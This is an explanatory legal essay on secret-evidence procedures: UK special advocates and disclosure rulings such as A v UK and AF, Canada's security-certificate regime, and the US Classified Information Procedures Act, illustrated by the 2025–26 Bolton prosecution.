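Mr Justice Swift, who later became SIAC's chairman, tried to give the special advocates' office a wider role. He was concerned that ministers were taking too long to bring a secret relocation policy into line with an earlier court ruling. In October 2024 he listed a closed hearing on his own initiative, although nobody had brought a claim. He ordered ministers to update the policy and to report future changes to the judge in charge of the court and to the Special Advocates' Support Office, which assists advocates with their cases. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that he had exceeded his powers, partly because the hearing had no excluded party for a special advocate to represent. Special advocates therefore cannot act as general inspectors of secret policy, even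 when the people it affects do not know they have grounds to complain.

### Canada's rule on contact

Canada's earlier practice helped inspire the British system, but Canada did not give special advocates to people facing removal under a security certificate until its courts intervened. Canada uses security certificates to remove non-citizens on security grounds, and the procedure can rely on secret evidence. In *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the procedure denied people a fair hearing because they could not learn the case against them and answer it. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that the judge could not make up for the lack of a challenge from someone who knew the facts. The court accepted the aim of protecting national security but, as the Asper Centre's *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* explains, found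 that the procedure restricted people's rights more than necessary.

Canada's Parliament responded by creating special advocates. Forcese and Waldman, in *A Bismarckian Moment*, called the result "potentially half-hearted". A special advocate who has received the secret evidence needs a judge's authorisation to talk to anyone about the case. In *Harkat (Re)*, Noël (2009) held that the judge has broad discretion to give it, provided that no confidential information is disclosed in a way that would cause harm. The special advocates for Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian facing removal, wanted to talk to special advocates in other security certificate cases. Noël let them, partly because it would help them do their job.

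Harkat later argued that even the new system was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014). The Canadian Council for Refugees condemned the decision the same day in *Supreme Court Harkat decision maintains fundamentally unfair process for non-citizens* (2014).

The Canadian and British rules are more alike than is usually suggested. Both let a judge authorise contact, and both forbid the judge to allow harmful disclosures. Canada's broad discretion should help most with useful, low-risk messages, such as the request Noël granted, but it cannot help an advocate whose only useful question would identify the informer.

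### Who appoints and supports the advocate

Excluded parties have to trust their special advocates because they cannot check what the advocates do. The early British system made that trust difficult, since the law officers who appointed the advocates were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers who had detained the excluded parties. Some people detained under the 2001 Act refused to take part in their SIAC appeals at all.

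In 2005 a House of Commons committee recommended letting excluded parties choose their special advocates from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and almost all excluded parties have since chosen their own advocates, according to Chamberlain. The law officers still make the formal appointment.

The excluded party's choice of advocate is subject to what government lawyers call the taint check. Officials consider whether the advocate learned secrets in earlier cases that they might let slip when they first meet the new client. If so, the excluded party must either choose someone else or do without that first conversation. Advocates told Ouseley that the check could take weeks, that the results seemed inconsistent and that officials gave no reasons. Ouseley thought some check was justified but wanted published guidance, brief reasons and a quick review. The advocate who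 knows most about a region or an agency is the one a claimant should want, but is also the most likely to fail the check.

Special advocates need support staff as well as independence. The Special Advocates' Support Office, created in 2006, carries closed documents to and from them, prepares papers and handles requests to communicate. It is part of the Government Legal Department, whose lawyers represent the government in the same cases, but its staff are supposed to work separately from those lawyers. Support is also a government responsibility in Canada, where the justice minister keeps the list of special advocates and must make sure they have proper support, according to the Department of Justice Canada (2015).

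In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court rejected an argument that the Support Office's position made closed procedures unfair. Lord Mance saw no reason to doubt that the separation worked. He added that if an advocate or a court suspected a gap, it would "at once be brought to light".

The arrangements were weaker in Northern Ireland when Ouseley reported. Special advocates there often read closed material on premises provided by the police, the Ministry of Defence or the Northern Ireland Office, even though those bodies could be on the other side of the case. Special advocates outside Northern Ireland were also dissatisfied. Rogerson (2024) reported that 25 special advocates had refused new appointments until the government dealt with defects in the system.

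### The raid on the safe

The separation between the Support Office and the rest of the Government Legal Department failed on 20 January 2026 in al-Libi's case. Chamberlain set out what happened in his judgment of 19 June.

Al-Libi had chosen Tim Buley KC and Rachel Toney as his special advocates. Toney had previously been a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, who made similar claims about British complicity in his torture and settled his case in July 2025. She therefore knew what the agencies had disclosed to the special advocates in that case, and argued that it should be the starting point in al-Libi's. She still had the Zubaydah files and her notes on them in a safe at her barristers' chambers, though she had asked the Support Office in July and again in November to take some of the files away.

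Toney drew on the files at a closed hearing in November 2025. The government's own counsel also discussed the Zubaydah disclosure, and nobody objected. On 2 December an MI6 caseworker told government lawyers that Toney should not have access to the material. Two weeks later Chamberlain ruled in Toney's favour on how widely the government had to search, and set another hearing for 23 February. When the Support Office asked for the files on 14 January, Toney asked to keep them until after that hearing and said she might take the matter to the judge if the government disagreed.

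An MI6 lawyer responded that Toney had weakened the agency's trust in her, and wanted her to confirm that she had made no unauthorised copies. The lawyer also said MI6 was considering reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. On 20 January an MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General as well, pointing out that special advocates hold their appointments at the Attorney General's discretion.

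At 2.08 that afternoon, a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney that staff would collect the files that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out, that staff would need her help to find the right papers, and that she did not agree to anyone removing notes written by her or other special advocates. The officer had probably already left, and he could not read his work email on his phone.

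After three o'clock, a security officer, a member of the Support Office and a member of the legal team acting against al-Libi arrived at Toney's chambers, where staff gave them access to the safe. They took the Zubaydah files. They also took some papers from her separate work as counsel to the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, but put those back when they realised the mistake. They then deleted the Zubaydah folder from her secure laptop.

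The next day Toney called this "totally unacceptable". The security officer believed that anything she drafted from highly classified material belonged to the department, which could take it back at any time. When she went to see her papers on 23 January, security staff insisted on staying in the room. Before she arrived, one of them had told colleagues that she could have been prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to let them take the material.

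On 29 January the special advocates asked Chamberlain to order the return of the papers. He did so on 6 February, with the government's consent, and allowed them to use the papers at the next hearing. The breach came to light quickly, as Lord Mance had said a breach would, but only after a member of the opposing legal team had been to the safe. The head of the Government Legal Department apologised to Toney and called the episode "a collective failure".

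### What the judge decided

Al-Libi's lawyers argued that the government had carried out an unlawful search to weaken an advocate who was causing it trouble. Chamberlain rejected both claims. He found that the search was not unlawful, because Toney's chambers had let the visitors in and the visitors had not seen her email refusing consent. He accepted that MI6's urgency came directly from her very effective use of the files. But MI6 had first asked for them before it knew she was using them in al-Libi's case, and it believed she had no right to do so. He also accepted MI6's general security reasons for objecting, but these are in the closed evidence, so al-Libi cannot assess them.

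MI6 was partly right about the law. In ordinary civil cases, someone who receives an opponent's documents may use them only in that case, unless they have already been covered at a public hearing, the court gives permission, or the people who disclosed and own them agree. Buley argued that this rule did not apply to special advocates because they are not parties. Chamberlain thought exempting them would be "anomalous and unprincipled". The rule limits what people can do with documents an opponent was forced to hand over, and he saw no reason for it to depend on having a client or on the hearing being public. He acknowledged that he did not strictly need to decide the point, because the government had by then agreed to let the advocates use the files.

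The ruling matters because special advocates sometimes use what they learned in one case to show that the government has failed to disclose something in another. They can still do this, but if the government objects they must first ask the court, as Toney had proposed.

Chamberlain was much harsher about how officials had behaved. He said there had never been any basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. The government's counsel withdrew the suggestion only when the judge pressed him at a hearing in March. The idea of reporting her to a regulator showed "a complete misunderstanding" of the litigation. There was no need to collect the papers within an hour or so, or while she was out. The Support Office should have resisted, and it was "glaringly inappropriate" for anyone from the opposing legal team to be there.

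He was also worried about what else the safe might contain. Letters from an open representative to a special advocate are legally privileged, so the other side has no right to see them. It is less clear whether privilege covers an advocate's notes on closed material, because the advocate has no client in the usual sense. Chamberlain thought it would be "grossly unfair" for the government's side to see the notes either way. The visitors had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and no government lawyer had read them. But officials seemed not to have considered that special advocates often keep papers from several cases in the same safe.

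He accepted that officials may sometimes need to move closed material somewhere safer, because some of it could put lives at risk. But he said that, at a minimum, only people working for the Support Office should collect it. When a case ends, that office should store an advocate's confidential notes securely or destroy them, and never let the other side have them.

Chamberlain put off deciding whether the court should take any further action until the government had produced a protocol for handling these papers. The Government Legal Department, whose staff had emptied the safe, was to write the protocol after consulting special advocates, the courts and the intelligence agencies.

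## How much a UK court must tell the accused

Special advocates can rarely question the people they represent after seeing the secret evidence, so they depend on what those people tell them beforehand. Someone who has heard only that he is a danger to national security may not know to mention a receipt that would clear him. In the most serious cases, the accused must therefore know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, even if the evidence and its sources stay secret. The European Court of Human Rights set this rule in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* in February 2009, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied it that June. Many other cases, including deportation appeals in SIAC, have no such requirement.

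### How the Strasbourg court sorted the detainees

Eleven of the sixteen foreign nationals whom the government had detained under the 2001 Act brought the case. The Act let the Home Secretary hold suspected international terrorists without trial if he could not deport them. SIAC had heard their appeals. It needed to find only reasonable grounds to suspect that a man was a terrorist, a test that it said fell "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities". Two of the eleven had chosen to leave for Morocco and France, so the judges in Strasbourg considered the fairness of the hearings for the other nine.

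The European Court of Human Rights accepted that al-Qaeda had created a public emergency, and saw no basis for finding that the government had kept too much secret. But the detainees had faced what looked like indefinite detention, so they were entitled to substantially the same guarantees as defendants in a criminal trial. Special advocates could help make up for the secrecy, but not "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough to instruct them.

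A hearing could meet this standard in two ways. The government could disclose most of its evidence and win mainly on the disclosed evidence, or it could keep most of the evidence secret but make specific allegations. The Court's example was an allegation that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi or another reason for being there without knowing who had reported him. A hearing was unfair if the open material "consisted purely of general assertions" and SIAC had based its decision "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

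Five of the nine applicants had been told enough to answer the allegations against them. The sixth applicant, for example, knew that the government accused him of helping an Algerian called Abu Doha to buy satellite phones and other equipment worth £229,265 for Islamist fighters. He could have said what the phones were for, and SIAC could decide his appeal on the open evidence alone. The eleventh applicant received surveillance photographs of a trip to St Albans in September 2001. SIAC remarked that he had not explained why he went there or who was with him. Three of the five had stayed away from their hearings, and the special advocates for two of them had taken no active part in the closed sessions. This did not make the hearings unfair, because the test is whether the accused could have answered the allegations, even if he did not.

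The other four applicants won, even though SIAC had been careful to rely only on material that, in its view, could not have an innocent explanation. The first applicant knew that the government was relying on large sums that had passed through his bank accounts, and said that he raised money for a school, wells and food in Afghanistan. The tenth knew that the government accused him of raising money through fraud. But the evidence linking the money to terrorism was closed in both cases, so each man could explain the source of the money but could not answer the alleged link to terrorism. The government alleged that the third applicant was a key member of a Tunisian group, which he said he had never heard of, and that he was in regular contact with extremists, whom it did not name.

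The fifth applicant's win is harder to explain. He had seen surveillance reports that placed him at a camp in Dorset in July 1999, and he knew what had been found in his house, including a fatwa by Osama bin Laden. The ninth applicant also knew about the Dorset camp, and he lost. The Court nevertheless called the allegations against the fifth applicant general and noted that SIAC had relied largely on closed material. Presumably the details he knew did not decide his appeal. If so, a government cannot satisfy the test by disclosing many minor facts while leaving the main accusation vague.

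### What the House of Lords made of it

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), three men known as AF, AN and AE challenged control orders in the House of Lords. The orders restricted them on the basis of reasonable suspicion. One allegation against AE, an Iraqi, was that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", which he could do little more than deny. AF, who had British and Libyan nationality, had been told the names of some of his alleged extremist contacts and had shown that his links with them were innocent. Everyone agreed that the open material gave no reasonable grounds to suspect him, and that the case against him was in the closed material.

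In an earlier round of the litigation in 2007, most of the judges thought that a hearing could sometimes be fair even when the accused knew very little. They also seemed to accept that secrecy did no harm if the judge was sure that the accused could have no answer. The Strasbourg ruling came less than two weeks before the nine judges in *AF* began hearing argument. Lord Rodger wrote that "Strasbourg has spoken, the case is closed", and all nine allowed the men's appeals, some reluctantly.

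Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, held that a hearing is unfair if the accused is given only general assertions and the closed evidence is decisive, however strong that evidence is. Lord Hope said this applies even to people who seem to have no conceivable answer. He added that the accused is entitled to a statement of the allegations but not to the evidence or its sources, and that "detail must be met with detail". Lord Brown pointed out that this is still much less than a criminal defendant gets. A criminal conviction cannot rest decisively on an anonymous witness, whereas a control order could rest on a witness whose name and evidence the accused never learned.

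The court could not uphold the order if the Home Secretary would not disclose enough. The ruling led to the orders on AE and AF being revoked, according to *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, a later High Court judgment on whether the two could claim damages.

### One allegation at four levels of detail

Suppose an informer tells MI5 that a mechanic called Martin gave £6,000 in cash to a man called Farrow in the back room of a Leeds café, and that Farrow spent it on sending recruits to a training camp. In fact, Martin was buying Farrow's van. The government could put the allegation to him in any of these forms:

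1. *Martin has been involved in terrorism-related activity.* He can deny it and call people who will speak well of him. He has no reason to tell the special advocate about the van.
2. *Martin has helped to fund an extremist group.* This sounds more specific, and he can now open his bank records and explain his donations to charity. But he paid for the van in cash, and it would not occur to him that anyone had mistaken the sale for fundraising.
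3. *In March, in Leeds, Martin gave Farrow several thousand pounds in cash to send recruits to a training camp.* He can say that the money was for a van and produce the advertisement and the registration papers. The special advocate can then put this explanation to the MI5 witness in the closed hearing.
4. *On the evening of 14 March, someone in the back room of the café saw Martin count out £6,000 and heard him say it was "for the trip".* He can now challenge the informer as well. He might say that one of the people in the room owes him money, or that the trip was his journey to collect the van.

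The Strasbourg test requires something like the third version. The special advocate has the fourth version from the start, and may be able to show that the informer has lied before or has given two different dates. But the special advocate does not know about the van, and without evidence the court will give little weight to a guess that the payment was innocent.

But the third version does not always protect the informer. If only Martin, Farrow and the informer knew about the payment, Martin would know from any mention of it who had talked. Lord Brown accepted in the House of Lords that an allegation sometimes cannot be separated from the evidence for it, or the evidence from its source, and said that national security may need to give way in those cases.

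### Whether the judge can know that there is no answer

The judges disagreed about whether Strasbourg was right to require a minimum level of disclosure in every case. Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust a judge who has heard only one side and is certain that the other could say nothing useful.

Lord Justice Sedley, who had dissented when *AF* was in the Court of Appeal, thought such certainty was worth little. The House of Lords quoted his warning that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Most barristers, he wrote, have called a respectable witness whose evidence seemed unanswerable, only to see it discredited by ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination. So if a judge asks what difference disclosure would have made, the answer may be that "you can never know". Lord Hope saw much force in this. Lord Scott also agreed, and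 thought English common law would have required the same minimum disclosure even without the Strasbourg court's case law.

Lord Phillips was only partly convinced. The government had to show only reasonable suspicion, and he thought that closed evidence would sometimes be so strong that nothing the accused said could dispel it. But he recognised that the low threshold is also dangerous, because officials can form a reasonable suspicion by misreading innocent facts that only the accused can explain. A judge cannot reliably tell these two kinds of case apart. He also thought that people and their families would understandably resent restrictions that nobody had properly explained, and that the public should not have to take it on trust that justice had been done.

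In 2007 Baroness Hale had expected judges and special advocates to be able to make most of these hearings fair, but she now called herself "far too sanguine". The special advocates had since told the court how seldom they persuaded a judge to release anything. Judges treated information given to the accused as if it were going to the whole world. They also counted disclosure as harmful if it merely strengthened his suspicion about a source, such as a suspicion that his phone was being tapped. In its response to the government's review of the 2013 Act, JUSTICE complained that courts seemed too ready to accept the government's reasons for secrecy. If special advocates usually lose these arguments, a fixed minimum of disclosure gives the accused some information even when they lose.

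Lord Hoffmann applied the Strasbourg ruling "with very considerable regret", because he thought it was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders. He accepted that telling people the case against them makes a correct decision more likely and spares them from feeling unjustly treated. He noted that seventeenth-century lawyers liked to cite the Book of Genesis, in which God asks Adam whether he has eaten from the tree, though he already knows. But God risked nothing by asking, whereas disclosing intelligence can be dangerous. Lord Hoffmann thought that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that a system which freed a thousand guilty men for fear of convicting one innocent man might not protect the public well enough.

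His fears had some support among judges who dealt with control orders. Mr Justice Mitting had ordered further disclosure in AN's case before the Strasbourg ruling, but "with disquiet", because the same reasoning might make control orders useless in a significant number of cases. Lord Hope responded bluntly that, if so, the system was unsustainable and people would have to face that.

Lord Hoffmann was right that it matters how often the accused could give a useful answer, but nobody had the figures. When a closed hearing goes wrong because the accused did not know what to answer, the mistake is unlikely to come to light. The cases suggest that useful answers were not so rare. AF was able to explain his links with the people the government named. In the first Strasbourg applicant's case, the government said that all his fundraising was for terrorism, and accepted that some of it was charitable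 only after he produced evidence. Both men weakened the case against them on the points they knew about, although this does not show that either was harmless, and the government's open allegations may have been its weaker ones.

### Cases with no fixed minimum

In August 2006 police investigating a plot to attack transatlantic flights arrested the brother and cousin of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer. They released the brother without charge, but the cousin is serving a life sentence for conspiracy to murder. Although nothing suggested that Tariq was involved, the Home Office suspended him and later withdrew his security clearance, saying that people connected with the plot might pressure him to abuse his position. He claimed that it had discriminated against him because of his race or religion, and the employment tribunal ordered a closed procedure.

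In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by eight votes to one, with Lord Kerr dissenting, that Tariq was not entitled to a gist. Two lower appeal courts had held that he was. Lord Mance explained that Strasbourg had been balancing secrecy against a person's liberty. He put control orders and freezing orders in the same category as detention because they also restrict personal freedom directly, and judges in the *Bank Mellat* litigation later required a gist for a company under financial restrictions. Tariq, by contrast, was bringing a civil claim and could win only damages. Lord Mance also relied on older Strasbourg decisions about vetting. In one of them, the Swedish authorities had lawfully used secret police information to refuse a man a technician's job at a museum next to a naval base, without letting him challenge that information.

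The distinction between bringing a claim and defending one is not always clear. Tariq went to the tribunal because the government had already taken away his security clearance, and a finding that he was open to pressure from terrorists could affect him for years. But he knew roughly what he had to answer, since he said at the outset that the Home Office was worried about his relatives.

Tariq's case also shows that officials can ask for more secrecy than they need. When the tribunal gave its reasons for ordering a closed procedure, the minister made it shorten one paragraph and leave out another. Tariq received the full version almost two months later, possibly because the special advocate had objected. Lord Mance could not see how either passage was likely to affect national security.

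*Tariq* left open the possibility that some cases of this kind would require a gist. Brightmine's *Closed material procedure*, a guide to the decision for employers, explains that where liberty is not at stake, the need for a gist depends on whether withholding it would impair the essence of the right to a fair trial. Tariq took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which, Graham (2018) reports, clarified its earlier rulings and in effect approved the British approach. In *Ansari* in 2026, Chamberlain refused to order a gist, which kept the minimum disclosure within similar limits.

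The most surprising gap is in SIAC, where people appealing against deportation on national security grounds have no right to know even the essence of the case against them. In *W (Algeria)* in 2010, eight appellants argued that without this they could not contest the claim that they were dangerous. UK Human Rights Blog's *No right to gist of case before Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2010) explains why the Court of Appeal rejected their argument. The control order cases depended on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing when a court decides someone's civil rights, but Strasbourg had held in 2000 that decisions to expel foreigners do not fall under Article 6. The appellants therefore had only English law to rely on, and SIAC's rules plainly allow it to withhold even the essence of the closed material if disclosure would harm national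 security. Parliament had approved those rules knowing that they limited the right to a fair trial.

Lord Brown had already distinguished deportation from control orders in *AF*, partly because the deportees in another recent case were themselves accusing a foreign government of planning to mistreat them, so they did not need to be told the case they had to answer. That reasoning does not fit the people in *W (Algeria)*, who also had to answer the Home Secretary's claim that they threatened national security. They argued this, but the Court of Appeal held that the rules were too clear for it to matter. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered a different issue in the litigation, whether an appellant could keep a witness's identity secret, according to UKSC Blog's *Fairness versus diplomacy protecting witnesses in national security cases*.

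A man may therefore have a right to a gist if the government confines him to his home, but not if it deports him. In August 2005 the government told seven of the eleven Strasbourg applicants that it intended to deport them to Algeria or Jordan. The European Court of Human Rights later found that two of the seven, the fifth and tenth applicants, had unfair detention hearings because they had not been told enough. Under *W (Algeria)*, neither man would have a right to be told more in an appeal against deportation.

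## How a case runs under the US Classified Information Procedures Act

The case against John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, went through the early steps of CIPA and stopped before the later ones. Bolton kept diary-like notes of his work and sent them to his wife and daughter from personal email accounts. Hackers linked to Iran later broke into his email. In October 2025 a grand jury in Maryland charged him with eight counts of transmitting national defence information and ten of retaining it. He pleaded guilty to one count in June 2026, and Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison on 4 December (Walker, *Trump critic John Bolton gets six months behind bars*, 2026).

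Bolton already knew the secrets in his diary. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) distinguishes cases like his from terrorism prosecutions. In cases like Bolton's, the government mainly wants to keep secrets from the public, while in terrorism prosecutions it often wants to keep them from the defendant as well. The same sections of the Act govern both, but they disadvantage a terrorism defendant much more.

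Once prosecutors have brought charges, either side can ask for a conference at which the judge sets a timetable for the later steps. The government typically makes this request, according to its own motion in the prosecution of Trump and two employees over classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, reproduced by Just Security as *Government motion for a pretrial conference pursuant to CIPA* (2023).

### The protective order (section 3)

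If the government asks, the judge must issue an order restricting who may see the classified material that prosecutors hand over in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Both sides can argue about how strict the order should be, and they mainly argue about whether the defendant may read what the defence lawyers read.

Bolton did not contest his order, which Chuang signed on 24 November 2025, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Bolton*, but his lawyers still faced a slow wait for the evidence. Prosecutors told Chuang that the ten diary entries central to the case were too sensitive for an ordinary secure reading room, so the government was building a temporary one in Washington, All Rise News reported. The entries had no classification markings, and Bolton's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, said someone therefore had to work out "what line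 in a private diary is classified". The intelligence agencies had to review the material before the defence could see it, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. Chuang asked why this would take seven months. He also told prosecutors they should have done more of the work with the agencies before charging Bolton, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ says more charges against John Bolton could be filed* reports.

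### Lawyers who may not tell their clients

Defence lawyers generally need a security clearance to read classified discovery. If they cannot get one, the judge can appoint a lawyer who has one. If the judge also requires the defendant to have a clearance, a defendant who fails to get one depends on what his cleared lawyer is allowed to tell him.

This happened to Wadih El-Hage, who faced charges over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. He argued that the order had denied him the assistance of counsel guaranteed by the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in 2008. It thought that disclosure might lead to deaths, and noted that the lawyers could still discuss the "relevant facts" with him. The government had also declassified or formally admitted some of the other facts that the trial court considered relevant.

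Cleared counsel are better placed than a British special advocate because they take the defendant's instructions and can keep talking to him after reading the classified evidence. But they have to avoid revealing that evidence through their questions. Suppose prosecutors charge a shipping clerk with exporting drone parts, and his lawyer reads an intercepted call in which a colleague mentions a second set of labels. The clerk might know who printed them. The lawyer can ask how the warehouse handled its paperwork, but if the lawyer suddenly asks about labels, the clerk could guess that someone had been listening to his colleague's phone.

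In the Mar-a-Lago case, Judge Aileen Cannon objected to showing classified evidence to a defendant's lawyer but not to the defendant. She reasoned that a lawyer is the client's agent, so the government does not meet its duty to disclose evidence to a defendant by giving it to the lawyer and then threatening to prosecute the lawyer for sharing it. She also pointed out, in a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, that the ordinary discovery rule entitles the defendant to review the items. Her objection is most persuasive when the evidence concerns events the defendant took part in, because a lawyer reading alone may not notice errors in it. It matters less when the evidence concerns, say, how a satellite works.

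Jurors must see the evidence on which they convict, and the security rules exempt them from clearance and background checks. Prosecutors who want to prove guilt with a secret document must therefore be willing to show it to twelve unvetted people, which gives them a good reason to declassify it or do without it. They have no such reason to release a document that might help the defence, because it can stay with cleared counsel or, under the next step, the defence may never receive it.

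### What the government may hold back (section 4)

Section 4 lets the judge allow the government to delete classified information from discovery, summarise it, or instead admit the facts it would tend to prove. The government may make this request ex parte, meaning without the defence present. Defence lawyers may learn that a request exists, but they do not see what it says. If the judge grants the request, the court seals the government's statement and keeps it in case of an appeal.

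In Bolton's case, Chuang held an ex parte hearing on section 4 on 26 February 2026. The public notice appeared the same day and described the hearing in the past tense. Prosecutors filed a classified supplement in March and, after four extensions, a second ex parte request on 19 May.

The usual test is whether the information is "relevant and helpful" to the defence, which is stricter than the ordinary discovery rule that covers anything material to preparing a defence. In *United States v. Aref* (2008), the Second Circuit reasoned that CIPA presupposes a government privilege to withhold classified information, and that the government can use it to withhold evidence unless the evidence is relevant and helpful to the defence. The court thought a House of Representatives committee working on the Act had gone too far in writing that the state secrets privilege, which the government uses in civil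 cases, did not apply to criminal ones.

Information can be relevant without being helpful to the defence. Suppose the government has recorded phone calls in which a defendant talks about football with his alleged accomplice. The calls are relevant because they show the two knew each other. A judge might decide that they do not help the defence, because nobody mentions or denies the plot. But a defence lawyer might want to play twenty of these calls to the jury to show that the men were friends who talked only about football.

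The main complaint about section 4 is that the judge has to decide whether a document would help the defence without hearing from the people who know what the defence will be. The judge can reduce this problem by first asking the defence to explain its case in private, which is useful if the defence already has a theory but less so if the withheld document is what would have suggested one.

Defendants have tried to see these requests. On 1 November 2023 the judge in Trump's Washington prosecution over the 2020 election granted the government's request to withhold some classified information and summarise other parts, and refused to let the defence see the request (Just Security, *Opinion and order granting govt motion for CIPA s.4 protective order*, 2023). Cannon also refused access in February 2024, despite her objection to gagging cleared counsel. She held that she could decide the requests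 fairly without the defence and without impairing the defendants' rights (Just Security, *Order denying defendants motions for access to government CIPA Section 4 filings*, 2024).

One reason for excluding the defence is that its lawyers can hardly argue about whether they should see a document without learning what is in it. This reason is weaker when the lawyers already have the necessary security clearance, because the judge could hear them and still forbid them to tell the client what the document says. The government can reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

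Defendants have a stronger right to some kinds of evidence. Prosecutors must hand over anything they hold that tends to show the defendant is innocent, as well as earlier written statements by their own witnesses, which may contradict those witnesses' testimony. But the government can ask to redact or replace the classified parts of this material too, and the judge decides ex parte, without hearing from the defense, whether the edited version is good enough. A redaction could remove the detail that shows a witness has changed his story.

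The law also leaves unclear which files prosecutors have to search. They count as possessing information held by agencies "closely aligned with the prosecution", but in 2016 the Congressional Research Service could find no settled answer on whether this covers files that only an intelligence agency holds. It cited a 2006 ruling in the prosecution of Lewis Libby, a former White House official, in which the judge treated the CIA as closely aligned because it had been exchanging documents freely with the prosecutor. The rule is clearer in SIAC's practice note, under which the files of MI5 and MI6 count as the Home Secretary's own.

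At this stage an American defendant has less help than someone appealing to SIAC, where a special advocate reads the withheld document and argues for its release. The consequences of withholding are milder, though, because information that the judge lets the government withhold under section 4 does not go to the jury as evidence of guilt.

### The defence's notice (section 5)

The defence may itself want to reveal classified information that the defendant learned at work or received in discovery. The defendant must give written notice of it by a date the judge sets or, if the judge sets none, within 30 days before trial. He may not disclose the information until the government has had a reasonable chance to ask for a ruling.

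The Act requires the defendant's notice to give only a "brief description" of the classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2024 guide, courts have read this to mean a detailed account of the particular secrets the defendant believes he needs, so that the government is not surprised. If the notice is too vague, the judge can bar the defence from using the information.

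The rule works well against graymail, because a defendant can no longer leave prosecutors unsure what secrets he might reveal on the witness stand. It also gives an honest defendant a difficult choice. A former official who says his superiors approved his actions must list the secret meetings and messages that would prove it, and prosecutors can then prepare their witnesses. If he leaves something out because he does not yet see its importance, he can add it later, but he may lose the right to use it unless he adds it as soon as he expects to need it.

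### The closed hearing on admissibility (section 6(a))

After receiving the notice, the government can ask for a hearing on which of the listed secrets the defence may use. The defence takes part in this hearing, unlike in the ex parte stage. If the Attorney General certifies that a public hearing could disclose secrets, the judge must close it to the press and the public.

Before the hearing, the government must tell the defendant which classified information is at issue. If the government has already given him the information, it must identify it specifically. Otherwise, it may describe the information in general terms, as long as he has enough detail to prepare. The judge then decides whether each item is relevant and admissible, and must give written reasons for each decision before the trial or pretrial proceeding begins. If an item is admissible, the government can still propose a substitution.

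The judge has to predict which evidence will matter at trial, which is difficult. A document that looks marginal in a closed hearing may become important when a witness says something unexpected months later. The Act partly addresses this by letting the defendant ask the judge to reconsider before or during the trial. Prosecutors, in turn, can object to a question that might draw out a secret the judge has not already ruled on, and the judge must then find out what the answer is likely to be before the witness gives it.

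The two sides also argue on unequal terms. The government can explain to the judge in private why the defence does not need a document, but the defence must explain in front of the prosecutors why it does. The Act partly makes up for this. When the judge rules that the defence may use a secret, the government must normally disclose the evidence it plans to use in rebuttal, and the judge can exclude anything it fails to disclose.

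### Appeals before the trial (section 7)

The government can appeal immediately if the judge authorises disclosure of classified information, penalises the government for withholding it, or refuses a protective order the government sought. If the ruling comes before trial, the government has 14 days to appeal, and the trial cannot start until the appeal is decided. If the government appeals during the trial, the judge must adjourn until the appeal is decided. The appeal court must hear argument within four days of the adjournment and rule within four days of the argument.

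The Act gives the defendant no matching right to appeal early, so he normally has to wait until a jury has convicted him. The difference is justified because a higher court can overturn a wrongful conviction but cannot make a published secret secret again. It still disadvantages the defendant, particularly if he is in jail while the government appeals. If he later challenges a ruling under section 4, his lawyers have to argue about a document they have never read, while the appeal judges study the sealed copy.

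### How Bolton's case ended

Bolton's public docket shows no section 5 notice or section 6 hearing before he pleaded guilty on 26 June 2026, about five weeks after the second ex parte request. Because of the plea, he did not have to list the classified information he would need at trial, and the government did not have to put his diary before a jury. He agreed to forfeit $2.25 million, roughly what he had earned from his memoir.

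Secrecy still affected the sentencing. Prosecutors asked for five years, the most the plea agreement allowed, and Lowell asked for probation. Chuang said the prosecution had shown him, in a classified setting, that some of the notes concerned the country's most closely protected secrets, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). Without access to that material, the public cannot judge how serious the disclosures were or whether the six-month sentence was lenient.

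The government had asked Chuang to close any part of the hearing that dealt with classified information and to seal both sides' classified papers. Nine news organisations objected, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ demands secret courtroom to punish ex-White House insider turned critic* (2026). They relied on a 1986 appeal ruling, quoted in Palmer's *Trump Busted Trying to Punish Insider in Secret* (2026), that warned judges against "blind acceptance" of the government's claims that it needs secrecy. Bolton's own lawyers had filed some of the classified papers, so the request seems to have been meant to keep the material from the public, not from him.

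### The security rules and who controls clearances (section 9)

Section 9 requires the Chief Justice to issue rules for protecting classified information in court, after consulting the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Under these rules, the judge must appoint a security officer from the Department of Justice, who helps court staff and both sides obtain clearances and handle documents. Chuang approved the government's request for a security officer three weeks after the indictment. The officer comes from the department prosecuting the case, much as the UK's Special Advocates' Support Office belongs to the department whose lawyers oppose the special advocates. The government may also look into the trustworthiness of people working for the defence and report its findings to the judge.

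The executive branch, rather than the judge, decides who gets and keeps a security clearance, so a government could remove an opponent's lawyer from the secret part of a case by withdrawing the lawyer's clearance. The litigation over Mark Zaid's clearance will help settle whether courts can stop this.

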